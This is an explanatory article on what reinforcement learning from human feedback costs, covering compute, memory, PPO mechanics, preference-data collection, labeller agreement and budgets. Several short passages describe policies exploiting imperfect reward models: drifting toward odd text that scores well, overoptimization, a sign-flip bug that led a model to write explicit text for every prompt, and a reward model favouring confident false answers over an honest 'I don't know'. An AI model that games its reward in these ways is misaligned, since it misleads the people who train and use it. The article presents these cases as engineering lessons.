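# The cost of running reinforcement learning from human feedback at scale: compute, stability and preference data

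## How RLHF works and where its costs arise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Human raters compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to give higher numerical scores to the answers they prefer. The language model then answers new prompts, and training makes its high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers developed the method for qualities that are hard to define with rules, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is polite. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained this way.

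Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simpler alternative to RLHF, trains a model to reproduce existing example answers. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that RLHF is crucial for a strong model but takes far more computing, data and time than SFT. Most of these extra requirements follow from how RLHF works.

### The three steps

The standard recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. For example, a prompt might be "Why does ice float on water?" Answer A reads "Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the water around it." Answer B, which is fluent but wrong, reads "Ice is cold, and cold things rise."

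The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors write good answers by hand, and the model learns to give each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of those answers a high probability. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step. After pretraining, the long first stage on web text, a model tends to continue a question with similar text. After SFT it answers the question, but it may still write B as readily as A.

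Step two produces the reward model. A contractor reads A and B and marks A as better, which makes a preference pair. The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model, with the last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. Training lowers this loss on every pair:

loss = −log σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse))

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that the rater prefers the first. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.17, and training would push A's score up and B's down. Adding ten points to every score would change neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the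 difference.

Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt at once, rather than comparing two at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, which overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch prevented this. It also reduced computation, since nine answers then need nine passes through the model instead of 36. The reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) even when the policy had 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

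In step three the contractors drop out. The language model, now called the policy, receives a prompt from a third set of about 31,000, writes its own answer, and gets a score from the reward model. Training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before this step. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's: it is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). If the policy has become 20 times as likely to write answer A as the reference model was, the logarithm is about 3. With β set to 0.1 the charge for that answer is 0.3, and its reward of 1.2 shrinks to 0.9. The charge is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, trained on the kind of text that raters compared. A policy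 free to drift can end up writing odd text that scores well and that no rater would like. The final InstructGPT models had one more term in the objective, which kept training on ordinary web text during this step to limit losses on standard language benchmarks.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) did the maximising. It relies on a critic, another trained model that predicts the reward an unfinished answer will get. PPO makes tokens more likely when they turn out better than the critic predicted and less likely when they turn out worse. New answers are slow to produce, so developers often make several updates on the same batch. After the first update, the policy no longer quite matches the one that wrote the answers, so PPO tracks the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability at the time of writing. Once that ratio has moved past a set margin, commonly 20 percent, in the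 direction the update favours, a rule called clipping stops the token from contributing to the update. Clipping limits how far the policy moves within one batch, whereas the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the start of the step. Lambert notes that many runs make only one update per batch, in which case clipping never takes effect and the KL penalty provides nearly all the restraint.

PPO uses four models during training, while SFT uses one. Later algorithms use fewer than PPO. GRPO removes the critic, and DPO removes both the critic and the reward model.

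The results justified the effort in 2022, when contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many. Few leading developers now use this basic recipe alone. According to Lambert (2026) in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, developers added more stages in 2024, made large-scale reinforcement learning central from 2025, and moved in 2026 to training many specialist models and merging them into one. These longer pipelines still include SFT, learned rewards and reinforcement learning.

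### Human preferences and automatic checks

Much of the reinforcement learning in those pipelines uses no human preferences. If the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?", a short program can check whether the answer contains 408 and return a reward of 1 or 0. For code, the program runs a set of tests. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs no preference pairs and usually no reward model. Many RLVR recipes also omit the KL penalty.

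RLHF and RLVR otherwise work the same way. The policy writes answers, something scores them, and an update shifts the weights towards the tokens that led to good scores. Josh McGrath, who works on this stage of training at OpenAI, said in Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*, an interview from the end of 2025, that both are policy-gradient methods and differ in their input data. Developers also mix the two. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model of January 2025, combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. Large RL runs in 2026 rely heavily on language models as graders wherever no program can check the answer.

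An engineering improvement found on one kind of training often helps the other, but cost figures carry over less easily. Lambert reproduces Microsoft AI's measurements of a million rollouts (complete answers or task attempts) from one day of a production run. The median instruction-following rollout took 2 minutes and a single turn. The median software-engineering rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns, as the model called tools and read their output. Instruction following is closer to what RLHF usually trains, so a bottleneck measured on coding agents will probably look worse than the one in a chat-preference run.

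### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Both kinds of reinforcement learning differ from SFT in machine time because the policy has to generate text. A language model processes the tokens in a prompt much faster than it generates new ones. During prompt processing, called prefill, all the tokens are already available, so the graphics processor (GPU) works on them together. During generation, called decoding, each token depends on the ones before it, so the model must run once for every token.

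Decoding makes poor use of a GPU. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chip has to load all of the model's weights from memory to produce one token, and then has little arithmetic to do with them. Writing many answers in parallel lets each load serve many tokens, but the chip still spends most of its time waiting for memory. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a paper on running models for users, works through a case with 64 parallel answers on an Nvidia H20. Decoding did about 11 arithmetic operations for each byte fetched, and the chip can do 74 in the time it takes to fetch one. With the memory connection 80 percent busy, the arithmetic units were therefore running at 12 percent of capacity. Better code would not have helped much, because the ratio of arithmetic to bytes fetched comes from the work itself.

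SFT needs no decoding because the contractor's answer about ice already exists. The model processes the prompt and answer in one forward pass, which produces predictions at every position, and a backward pass then computes how to adjust the weights. Generating the same sentence during reinforcement learning takes about twenty sequential passes, and a reasoning model may take 10,000 to 100,000 or more on a hard problem. The reward model and the reference model can then process the completed answer in a single pass each, as in SFT.

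Decoding took most of the time in measurements from 2026, though all of them come from reinforcement learning in general and mostly from long reasoning or tool-using tasks. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports that decoding takes nearly 70 percent of the time of a training step on average, and *NgramRL* (2026) cites a share that can exceed 70 percent. *PEARL* (2026) breaks down one interval of a tool-using run, in which the model kept stopping to read new output from its environment. Prefill handled 97 percent of the tokens in 26 percent of the time, while decoding produced the other 3 percent in 74 percent of the time, taking about 80 times as long per token.

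### GPU-hours and FLOP

The cost of reinforcement learning can be measured in GPU-hours or in floating-point operations (FLOP), and decoding makes the two measures differ. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor occupied for one hour, however much arithmetic it does, while FLOP count the arithmetic itself. A GPU that decodes at 12 percent of its arithmetic capacity costs as much to rent as one running at full capacity, and so does a GPU that sits idle while another finishes a long answer. A FLOP count omits this idle time. On two RLVR tasks, with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, Jacob and colleagues found that idling and inefficient decoding together wasted 17 to 40 percent of the GPU-hours in each step.

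Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, converts FLOP into GPU-hours by dividing the FLOP of a run by the FLOP a GPU delivers per hour, which is its peak speed times the fraction of that speed in use. It assumes a fraction of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining and SFT, and 0.05 to 0.20 for reinforcement learning, because so much of the work in reinforcement learning is generation. At the midpoints, 10²¹ FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chip takes about 1,100 GPU-hours for SFT and 2,200 for reinforcement learning. At the extremes of these ranges, reinforcement learning could take seven times as many GPU-hours as SFT or a quarter fewer.

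Whether pretraining or reinforcement learning is the larger stage can depend on the unit of measurement. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Beam, a model from the company Reflection dated October 2026, used under 4.1 million GPU-hours for pretraining and about 7.1 million for reinforcement learning. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning's share of FLOP is smaller, because it spends much of its time sampling. If Epoch AI's midpoints held for Beam, the two stages would use roughly equal FLOP. GPU-hours are a better guide to the financial cost, while FLOP are a better guide to how much computation went into the model. Neither unit measures how long training takes. The Allen Institute for AI ran RLVR for another three weeks to improve its open model Olmo 3, and Lambert regards the extra time as a greater burden than the extra computing.

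### What a developer pays for

Machine time is only part of the expense. The table sets out the kinds of cost in RLHF and whether SFT has them too.

| Cost | What it covers | Present in SFT? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | People who write example answers and compare the model's answers | Written answers only |
| Reward modelling | Fitting the scoring model to the comparisons | No |
| Generation | Decoding the policy's answers | No |
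| Scoring | Reward model, reference model and critic reading each finished answer; in RLVR, running tests or a grader | No |
| Weight updates | Forward and backward passes through the policy and, with PPO, the critic | Yes, for one model |
| Failed runs | Machine time on runs that crash or make the model worse | Yes, but less often |
| Engineering time | Building the software, searching for settings, finding faults | Yes, for a simpler system |

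Published costs usually describe the final run, and the costs in the last two rows can be much larger. Lambert estimates that developing a recipe easily takes 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few training runs. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024 that combined preference training with a small RLVR stage, took something like a thousand or more experiments and evaluations on small models before the final version. SFT also requires experiments. Olmo 3's developers tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours in all. The reinforcement learning runs that followed took around five days, and the team lost at least one of those days to instability.

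## Collecting human comparisons, 2017–2026

People have to compare answers before a reward model can score anything, and faster chips do little to make that work cheaper. In 2017 a training run needed a few hours of this work. By 2023 Meta was collecting more than a million comparisons for one family of chat models, and the largest companies selling human data to AI developers now take in roughly a billion dollars a year.

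### From video clips to written answers

The method began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which behaviour was better. Each choice took three to five seconds. With 700 choices per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true score. Atari games took 5,500 choices each, with more mixed results. Collecting 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for a run cost about $25.

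Text takes longer to judge than a two-second clip. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, using labellers from the data company Scale AI. Each labeller picked the best of four answers, so they had to read the prompt only once for all four. An earlier version had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model improved. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make the model write more cheerfully or more descriptively, and using 20,000 gave no better results. Summarising articles was harder, and the team used 60,000 comparisons.

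For summaries they collected labels live. The policy kept training while people judged its newest answers, and the reward model retrained 19 times along the way. A formula set how many labels had to have arrived by the time the policy had written n answers:

labels due = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/T)²)

Here N₀ is the number of labels collected before training, N is the final number, and T is the number of answers in the whole run, 2 million. At the halfway point the last bracket equals 0.75, so three-quarters of the labels to be collected during training were due by then. If the labellers fell behind, training paused until they caught up.

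Live labelling went badly. A bug in data collection, reward modelling or policy training stopped all three, and the team often had to switch the live system off to find faults. By the time Scale identified a careless worker, some of that worker's labels had already gone into the reward model. The finished models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and on Reddit posts the labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy. They blamed data quality for their mixed results and recommended collecting labels in batches, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains.

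For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons of Reddit summaries in large batches, retraining on everything collected so far before sending out the next batch. They ended with 64,832 comparisons. Summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, against 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size.

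Later projects also collected comparisons in batches, but more frequently. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic gathered about 162,000 comparisons from conversations. They collected the last 22,000 over five weeks while updating the models roughly weekly. Meta's Llama 2, a chat model from 2023, relied on more than a million comparisons, which annotators delivered in weekly batches. Llama 3, in 2024, went through several rounds, and its annotators could also improve the better answer by editing it, which gave a third answer ranked above the other two.

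| Language-model project | Human comparisons | Collection | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 60,000 for summaries, best of four | Live | 38–46% for labellers with each other or with researchers (chance: 25%) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 pairs | Large batches | 77% for labellers with researchers on one subset (chance: 50%) |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings of 4–9 answers to 33,000 prompts | Mostly from supervised models | 73% between labellers (chance: 50%) |
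| Bai and colleagues | About 162,000 pairs | Two large sets, then weekly refreshes | 63% for workers with researchers (chance: 50%) |

The InstructGPT figure in the table looks small because it counts prompts rather than pairs. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, so the total is somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, though these overlap and provide less information than the same number of separate judgements.

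### Finding prompts and sampling answers

A pipeline starts with prompts, ideally similar to those users will later type. Stiennon and colleagues took theirs from about 3 million Reddit posts whose writers had added their own summaries. They kept posts from forums that a general reader could follow, with summaries between 24 and 48 tokens long, which left 123,169 posts. They kept the range of lengths narrow so that length would not become a proxy for quality.

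OpenAI had no equivalent collection of instructions, because users of the original GPT-3 rarely gave it any. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote the first prompts and answers. OpenAI trained an early model on some of them and put it on its public test page, where users typed in more instructions. Users wrote about 26,600 of the 33,200 prompts used to train the reward model. A notice told them that OpenAI might train on what they typed. Ouyang and colleagues used no data from customers who had built the models into their own products.

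User prompts bring problems that invented prompts don't. The InstructGPT team removed training prompts that contained personal information, so that the model would not learn customers' details. They also dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and took no more than 200 from any one user, so that a customer who submitted the same template thousands of times could not dominate the data. The remaining prompts were over 96 percent English, and nearly half asked the model to write something new.

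People find it easiest to choose between answers of clearly different quality, but the reward model will later have to rank answers from one policy, which are often close in quality. In the summarisation project, agreement ranged from about 65 percent for the weakest labellers comparing two samples from the same trained policy to about 85 percent for the best labellers comparing a supervised model's sample with a human summary. A close pair costs at least as much to label as an easy one and gives a noisier label.

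Stiennon and colleagues mixed human summaries with samples from supervised models, from trained policies and from "best-of-N" sampling, in which a model writes many answers and the reward model picks one. Bai and colleagues also used best-of-N sampling in their second set of data, usually with 16 answers. This slowed the interface and reduced what workers could earn per hour. Anthropic raised their pay after they pointed this out.

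Labelling only the most informative pairs might save money, but on some tasks it worked less well than picking pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues tested this by training several reward models on different samples of the data and sending people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most.

### Guidelines and labellers

The summarisation team first labelled many pairs themselves, then hired a few labellers to do the same and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. The instructions ranked capturing the essence of the post first and matching its style last. New labellers worked through a paid training set, which sometimes showed them immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They stayed only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. During real labelling, they wrote down what each summary seemed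 to mean before reading the post. This caught ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would have missed, but it made each pair take longer.

General instruction-following covers a much wider range of requests than summarisation, including offensive or dangerous ones. OpenAI therefore screened candidate labellers for InstructGPT on how well they spotted sensitive text, how often their rankings matched the researchers' and how they answered delicate prompts, with a rough cutoff of 75 percent agreement. Labellers put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward model learned a somewhat different standard from the one OpenAI used to judge the result.

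Bai and colleagues let workers decide what "helpful" meant, on the theory that varied opinions would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. About 20 people produced some 80 percent of the early data. The researchers read those people's conversations and kept the workers who wrote well, expecting good writers to be good judges too. They told workers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and workers often preferred answers with web links that led nowhere. Similarly, on a question about US presidential elections, the reward model scored a polished explanation with false details much higher than an honest "I don't know". However, researchers had written both answers, and the model had been trained only on machine-written ones.

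How labellers are paid affects what they produce. Anthropic got about 80 percent of its data from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn by the task and were much faster than those on Upwork, a freelancing site. But its researchers found it easier to get very careful work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. Stiennon and colleagues also paid by the hour. They ran a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call, which took researchers' time that the price per label doesn't include. Some of the work is unpleasant. When Anthropic asked people to provoke its models into harmful replies, it warned them that they might see upsetting text and let them switch to the ordinary task.

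### What agreement measures

Much of the disagreement between labellers comes from the task. If one summary is more accurate and the other more complete, two careful people can reasonably choose differently. Labellers for InstructGPT agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. OpenAI's own researchers also agreed only 73 percent of the time on summaries, rising to about 95 percent on pairs they had discussed with each other.

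A simple model gives a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each labeller finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two labellers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Labellers in the summarisation project agreed 72 percent of the time, which gives p = 0.83, or about one wrong label in six. A majority of three should be right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.92, and should agree with another single labeller of accuracy p 78 percent of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues compared three-person majorities with their own choices, agreement rose from 72 to 77 percent, close to the predicted 78. They still collected one label for most pairs, because three labels each would have left them with a third as many pairs.

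Random mistakes of this kind partly cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons, which helps explain how Anthropic's reward models could learn useful preferences from workers who agreed with its researchers only 63 percent of the time. But when many labellers share a habit, the reward model learns it too. Copied summaries did more damage to the 2019 project than ordinary noise would have, and the agreement rate between labellers could not have exposed the problem, because people with the same bad habit agree with each other.

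Agreement also depends on who the labellers are. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4 percent accuracy and those of labellers in the excluded group with 69.6 percent. Most of what the models learned therefore carried over to new labellers, at least to those hired through the same channels.

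### Auditing, splitting and versioning

Developers find careless labellers by planting questions with known answers. In the 2019 project, Scale mixed in test items on which several trusted labellers had agreed, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. The test items came from the original model, so as the policy changed, its answers stopped looking like them, and workers could in principle have told the two apart. Stiennon and colleagues gave all labellers some of the same questions, which made up 10 to 20 percent of each person's work. Most batches also repeated a comparison between a supervised model's summaries and the human ones, to check whether the labellers' standards were changing. The result stayed about the same.

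The summarisation team found that leaving out low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out workers with lower agreement did not help either. The checks were more useful for deciding whom to coach and whom to let go than for filtering labels.

Labellers can also notice faults that nobody is looking for. In 2019, a code change flipped the sign of the reward but left the text fluent. The guidelines had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write it in response to everything. The researchers were asleep and found out when the run had finished. They later suggested that any labeller should be able to stop a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can.

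Developers have to split the collected labels into training and test sets. Ouyang and colleagues split InstructGPT's prompts by user, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both sets. A random split would have put near-copies of one customer's prompts in both and overstated the model's performance for new customers. Anthropic split its own data in several ways. In one split, it held back 5 percent for ordinary testing. In another, it trained a separate reward model on each half of the data, so that researchers could train a policy against one and use the other to check for overoptimization.

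Developers need to track versions of a preference dataset because it keeps changing while in use. The summarisation project trained four successive reward models on roughly 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 labels. OpenAI revised its guidelines and the questions on its labelling form during the InstructGPT project, so labels from different months could reflect different instructions. Without a record of the date, the guidelines and the model behind each answer, a developer cannot tell whether a change in the labels came from the labellers or the model.

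### Why comparisons age

Comparisons can go out of date as the model improves, unlike supervised examples. For example, a reward model might learn from comparisons between correct and incorrect explanations of why ice floats. As training proceeds, the policy stops writing incorrect explanations and produces correct ones that differ in detail, tone or length. The old comparisons contain little evidence about which of these people would prefer, but the reward model still scores them, and the policy still moves towards those with higher scores.

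The effect appeared even in Pong. Christiano and colleagues trained one version only on comparisons from the start of the run, and it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. In the 2019 language experiments, labellers about two-thirds of the time preferred summaries from the model whose labels were collected during training to those from a model with the same number of labels collected beforehand. The two methods did equally well for cheerful and descriptive writing, possibly because those tasks needed so little data. Ziegler and colleagues also warned that results varied a good deal between runs.

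Bai and colleagues measured a related problem in their reward models, which became less accurate when both answers in a pair scored highly. Good answers are harder to tell apart, their scores lie closer together, and the early data contained few of them. Having workers compare answers from newly trained policies filled that gap. This added 22,000 comparisons to 96,000 older ones about helpfulness, and workers clearly preferred the resulting models. An experiment that held the amount of data fixed supported the result. The researchers noted that their workforce had probably improved during the project, which may explain some of the gain.

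Old comparisons keep some of their value. The summarisation team trained each new reward model on all the comparisons it had collected. By its published counts, more than half of the pairs in the final set compared human summaries and samples from the first two supervised models, and about 23 percent included an answer from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore add new comparisons to a dataset and keep the old ones. The recurring cost is keeping trained labellers available whenever a new policy is ready.

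### Writing an answer or judging a pair

SFT needs people as well, to write the example answers. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had the same trained labellers write summaries of passages from novels and judge pairs of summaries. Judging a pair was three times as fast as writing a summary.

They then trained models with 6 billion parameters on different mixtures of written summaries and comparisons. RLHF with 5,000 summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as supervised training on 10,000 summaries. With 10,000 of each, RLHF was significantly better than supervised training on 20,000 summaries. If writing a summary takes three times as long as making a comparison, RLHF used a third less labour in both cases. By the larger size, supervised training was gaining little from additional summaries, but comparisons were still helping.

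These figures count only the labellers' time, and the GPU costs of RLHF offset some of the saving. The three-to-one ratio is also specific to this task. Half of the answers contractors wrote for InstructGPT were 18 tokens or shorter, and ranking nine long answers could easily take longer than writing one that short.

Reading accounts for most of the cost of labelling long material. To judge a summary of a whole novel, a labeller normally has to read the novel, which Wu and colleagues estimated would make each label more than 50 times as expensive. They had the model summarise short sections and then summarise the summaries, so a labeller only had to read a few pages at a time. However, a labeller who sees one section cannot tell that a minor detail matters 200 pages later.

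### A worked budget

The summarisation project gives enough information for a rough budget. Stiennon and colleagues reported "thousands of labeler hours" for 64,832 comparisons. Two thousand hours would be just under two minutes per pair and six thousand would be five and a half, so the budget uses a cautious three minutes. It also uses the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, as the $36 estimate from 2017 did. Duplicates follow the 2019 project, in which 5 percent of the questions went to five people each, adding 20 percent to the number of labels. The last two rows assume that one label in ten is unusable and that the vendor keeps 30 percent of what the developer pays.

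| Item | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 64,832 pairs × 3 minutes = 3,242 hours, at $7.25 | $23,500 |
| Duplicate labels | × 1.2 | $28,200 |
| Rejected work | ÷ 0.9 | $31,300 |
| Vendor margin | ÷ 0.7 | $44,800 |

That comes to 69 cents per pair, nearly twice the wage alone. The share of rejected work could be far higher in a small project. Ziegler and colleagues found that finding good workers could easily take more labour than labelling the data for a short run, though a developer can spread that work over several projects.

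The costs in the table scale with hourly pay. At $30 an hour, the total would be about $185,000. At $100, a plausible rate for a specialist, it would be about $617,000, or $9.50 per pair. A specialist judging long technical answers would also need more than three minutes for each.

Collecting three labels for every pair would raise the minimum-wage total to about $112,000. Doubling the number of pairs instead would cost about $90,000, and in this project each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points to the reward model's accuracy. Doubling the size of the reward model added 1.8 points and required no new labels, so it is worth trying first.

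Labels probably cost more than the machine time of the final run. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days, or 7,680 GPU-hours, so matching even the minimum-wage budget would have required a price of $5.83 per GPU-hour. This comparison excludes failed experiments and the researchers' salaries.

### From comparisons to rubrics and environments

The market for this labour changed quickly after 2024. In the industry analysis *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026), Kourabi and Patel put Scale AI's 2024 revenue at more than $1.4 billion. After Meta absorbed most of the company, several competing developers largely stopped using it, because their orders would have shown Meta which data they wanted most. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Surge, a rival, had by then reached annualised revenue of close to $1 billion. These figures cover everything the companies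 sell, so it is unclear how much of the business is still preference labelling.

In the newer work, doctors, lawyers and finance professionals do more than pick an answer. They design tasks from their own fields, write model solutions and draw up rubrics, which list the points a good answer should contain. Some also grade the answers. The professionals' contracts usually last at least three months. Writing a rubric takes longer than making a comparison, but a grader can apply it to every answer the policy writes to that task, including answers from later versions of the policy. Rubrics therefore avoid part of the ageing problem, though they can miss points their writers forgot to include.

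Other suppliers build environments, working copies of software in which a model can practise. This spending is mostly for reinforcement learning with checked results and has little to do with human preferences. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 such companies, most of them with fewer than 20 employees. A copy of a website such as DoorDash often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. At the minimum-wage rate above, $20,000 would buy about 29,000 preference pairs. The website has the advantage that the developer can reuse it to train later models without paying again.

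Programming tasks need even less human labour, because tests that programmers already wrote for their own code in their ordinary jobs can grade the answers. The public project SWE-rebench started with about 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. Its software kept only changes that met several conditions, including that at least one test failed before the change and all the failing tests passed after it. This left 21,336 usable tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

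Developers get human data in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, which keeps prices down but gives it many suppliers to manage. OpenAI buys from fewer companies and spends more overall. It is also building its own human-data team, which would save it the vendors' margin. xAI has hired its own "AI tutors" from the start.

Human comparisons are still used. Spending on photography, music and design has risen, and no test can settle which result is better in those fields. OpenAI's GDPval is a set of more than 1,000 professional tasks written with experts who average 14 years of experience. Experts choose between a model's work and a human professional's. Contractors made the same kind of choice between two clips in 2017, but the work compared in GDPval can take a professional several hours to produce.

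## Why a PPO step costs more than a supervised step, 2022–2023

For the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, OpenAI reported 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute for SFT and 60 for PPO. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pretraining GPT-3, the model on which InstructGPT was built, had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so SFT and PPO together took less than 2 percent as much compute as pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the cost of aligning a model was "modest relative to pretraining", and that more work on alignment would serve OpenAI's customers better than a larger model.

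In the same figures, PPO used 12 times as much compute as SFT, probably mostly because it included training on web text. The final models kept training on pretraining data during PPO, with eight pretraining examples for each of the 256,000 answers the policy wrote, or about 2 million in total. If each example filled the model's context of about 2,000 tokens, this data accounts for roughly 50 of the 60 petaflop/s-days. The same method gives about 5 petaflop/s-days for SFT, which trained on 13,000 examples 16 times each, and this fits the SFT figure. On this estimate, PPO itself took about 10 petaflop/s-days, twice as much as SFT for a quarter more examples. OpenAI did not publish a breakdown.

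The figures count only the arithmetic in single completed runs, so they exclude labour, idle GPUs and hyperparameter searches. OpenAI tried five learning rates for SFT at the largest model size, which would have taken about 25 petaflop/s-days if all five runs were completed. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the data and all the training runs, including experimental ones, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but they did not give the fraction.

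### Six calls on four models

*REAL* (Mei, Fu et al., 2024), a paper on faster RLHF software, divides a PPO step into six calls on four models. The first call is generation. At each step, InstructGPT's policy generated answers to 512 prompts, one token at a time, while the software recorded each chosen token's probability.

Three models then process the finished answers. The reward model scores them, the reference model computes the probabilities for the KL penalty, and the critic predicts, after each token, what the final reward will be. If the critic's prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.9 at the words "less dense", PPO gives those words much of the credit for the score. The three calls are independent, so they can run in parallel.

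The last two calls train the policy and the critic. Training moves the critic's predictions closer to the rewards the answers received. OpenAI split each batch of 512 prompts into eight groups of 64 and updated the weights after each group. The updated policy then generated answers to the next 512 prompts. The full run had 500 such steps.

SFT on the same texts would need only one of the six calls, the one that trains the policy. It would also avoid most of the waiting in PPO, where scoring cannot start until an answer is complete, training needs the scores, and the next round of generation needs the new weights.

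### Memory for four models

A parameter in training takes about 16 bytes of GPU memory. The weight takes 2 bytes, and its gradient, the correction computed in the backward pass, takes another 2. The other 12 hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimiser. A frozen parameter needs only the 2 bytes for its weight, about an eighth as much. *An Adaptive Placement and Parallelism Framework for Accelerating RLHF Training* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the same eight-to-one ratio.

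With 7 billion parameters in each model, the policy and the critic take 112 GB each, and the reward and reference models take 14 GB each. That makes 252 GB, compared with 112 GB for SFT. Nvidia's A100, the standard training chip of the time, had 40 or 80 GB of memory. With the 80 GB version, PPO needs at least four chips to hold the models, and SFT needs at least two.

Generation also needs memory for a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Mei and colleagues used, the cache takes about 0.13 MB per token. A prompt and answer totaling 2,048 tokens therefore need 0.27 GB, and a batch of 512 such pairs needs 137 GB, more than the policy's entire training state.

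Training also needs memory for temporary data. Llama 3 has 128,000 possible tokens at each position, and storing a probability for each one across a batch of that size takes about 250 GB. Because of this, Mei and colleagues could not pair a 70-billion-parameter policy with a critic larger than 13 billion parameters, even with 128 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips.

A small critic saves a lot of memory. By the same arithmetic, SFT of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model needs 2,800 GB. PPO with four models of that size would need 6,300 GB, but OpenAI's reward model and critic had only 6 billion parameters each, which reduces the total to about 3,260 GB.

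### Arithmetic and time

A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process a token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass needs about 4N more, so training costs 6N per token. If all four models have N parameters and train on each answer once, the cost per answer token is

2N (generation) + 3 × 2N (scoring) + 2 × 6N (training) = 20N

compared with 6N for SFT, or 3.3 times as much. Every further pass over the same answers adds 12N. With a very small reward model and critic, the total falls to about 10N, because almost all the remaining work belongs to the policy and the reference model.

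Mei and colleagues timed each call for a policy and critic of 7 billion parameters on 16 H100s. The batch had 512 prompts, with 1,024 tokens in each prompt and each answer. The timings below come from their baseline, in which all the models share all the GPUs and run one after another.

| Call | Arithmetic per token | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Generation by the policy | 2N | 44.2 |
| Scoring by the reward model | 2N | 7.3 |
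| Scoring by the reference model | 2N | 7.6 |
| Scoring by the critic | 2N | 6.8 |
| Training the policy | 6N | 24.7 |
| Training the critic | 6N | 24.3 |

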